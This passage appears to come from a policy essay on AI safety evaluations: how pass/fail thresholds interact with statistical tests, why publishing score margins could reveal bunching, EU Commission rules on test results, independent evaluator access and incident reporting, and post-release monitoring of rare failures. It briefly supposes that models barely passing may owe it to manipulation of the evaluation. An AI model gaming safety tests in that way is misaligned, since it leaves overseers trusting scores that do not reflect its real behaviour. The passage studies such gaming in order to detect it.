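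Verdicts near a threshold can depend on small technical choices. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models were 0.46 points apart on about 10,000 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so the gap was significant at the 0.05 level by only one of them. Reporting the gap and its interval gives readers the same information whichever test is used.

Publishing each model's distance from the threshold would also let outsiders plot a histogram and look for bunching, which nobody can do with a list of passes. Customers could prefer models that passed comfortably, which would give developers some reason to score well above the threshold. Publishing the distances wouldn't itself block any models, but it has other drawbacks. If the threshold is secret, publication would reveal it, and detailed results on dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse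 a model. Round numbers might also become new targets if buyers treat a score like 95 as special.

Under the European Commission's chapter, developers must give the AI Office all the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and details of their safety margins. They only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

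Checks after release can show whether the original score predicted how a model behaves in use. Suppose an evaluator compares how often models that barely passed and models that passed by 5 points give harmful responses in real conversations. If the models that barely passed do much worse than their scores predicted, luck or manipulation probably helped them pass. If they do about as well as predicted, the bunching is less worrying.

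Real use also provides enough data to study rare failures. Testing 500 prompts without a failure only rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, which a popular chatbot could supply quickly. Checking those conversations for failures is harder, because reviewers need a way to protect users' privacy, and an automatic grader that misses a type of harm before release will probably miss it afterwards.

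The chapter requires developers to monitor a model after release and, unless it qualifies as similarly safe, to give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Developers must also report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death.

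A company can withdraw a hosted model if it does badly on these checks, though a false alarm might lead the company to withdraw a good model. The checks may come too late if the weights have already been published or if a single user could cause the harm.
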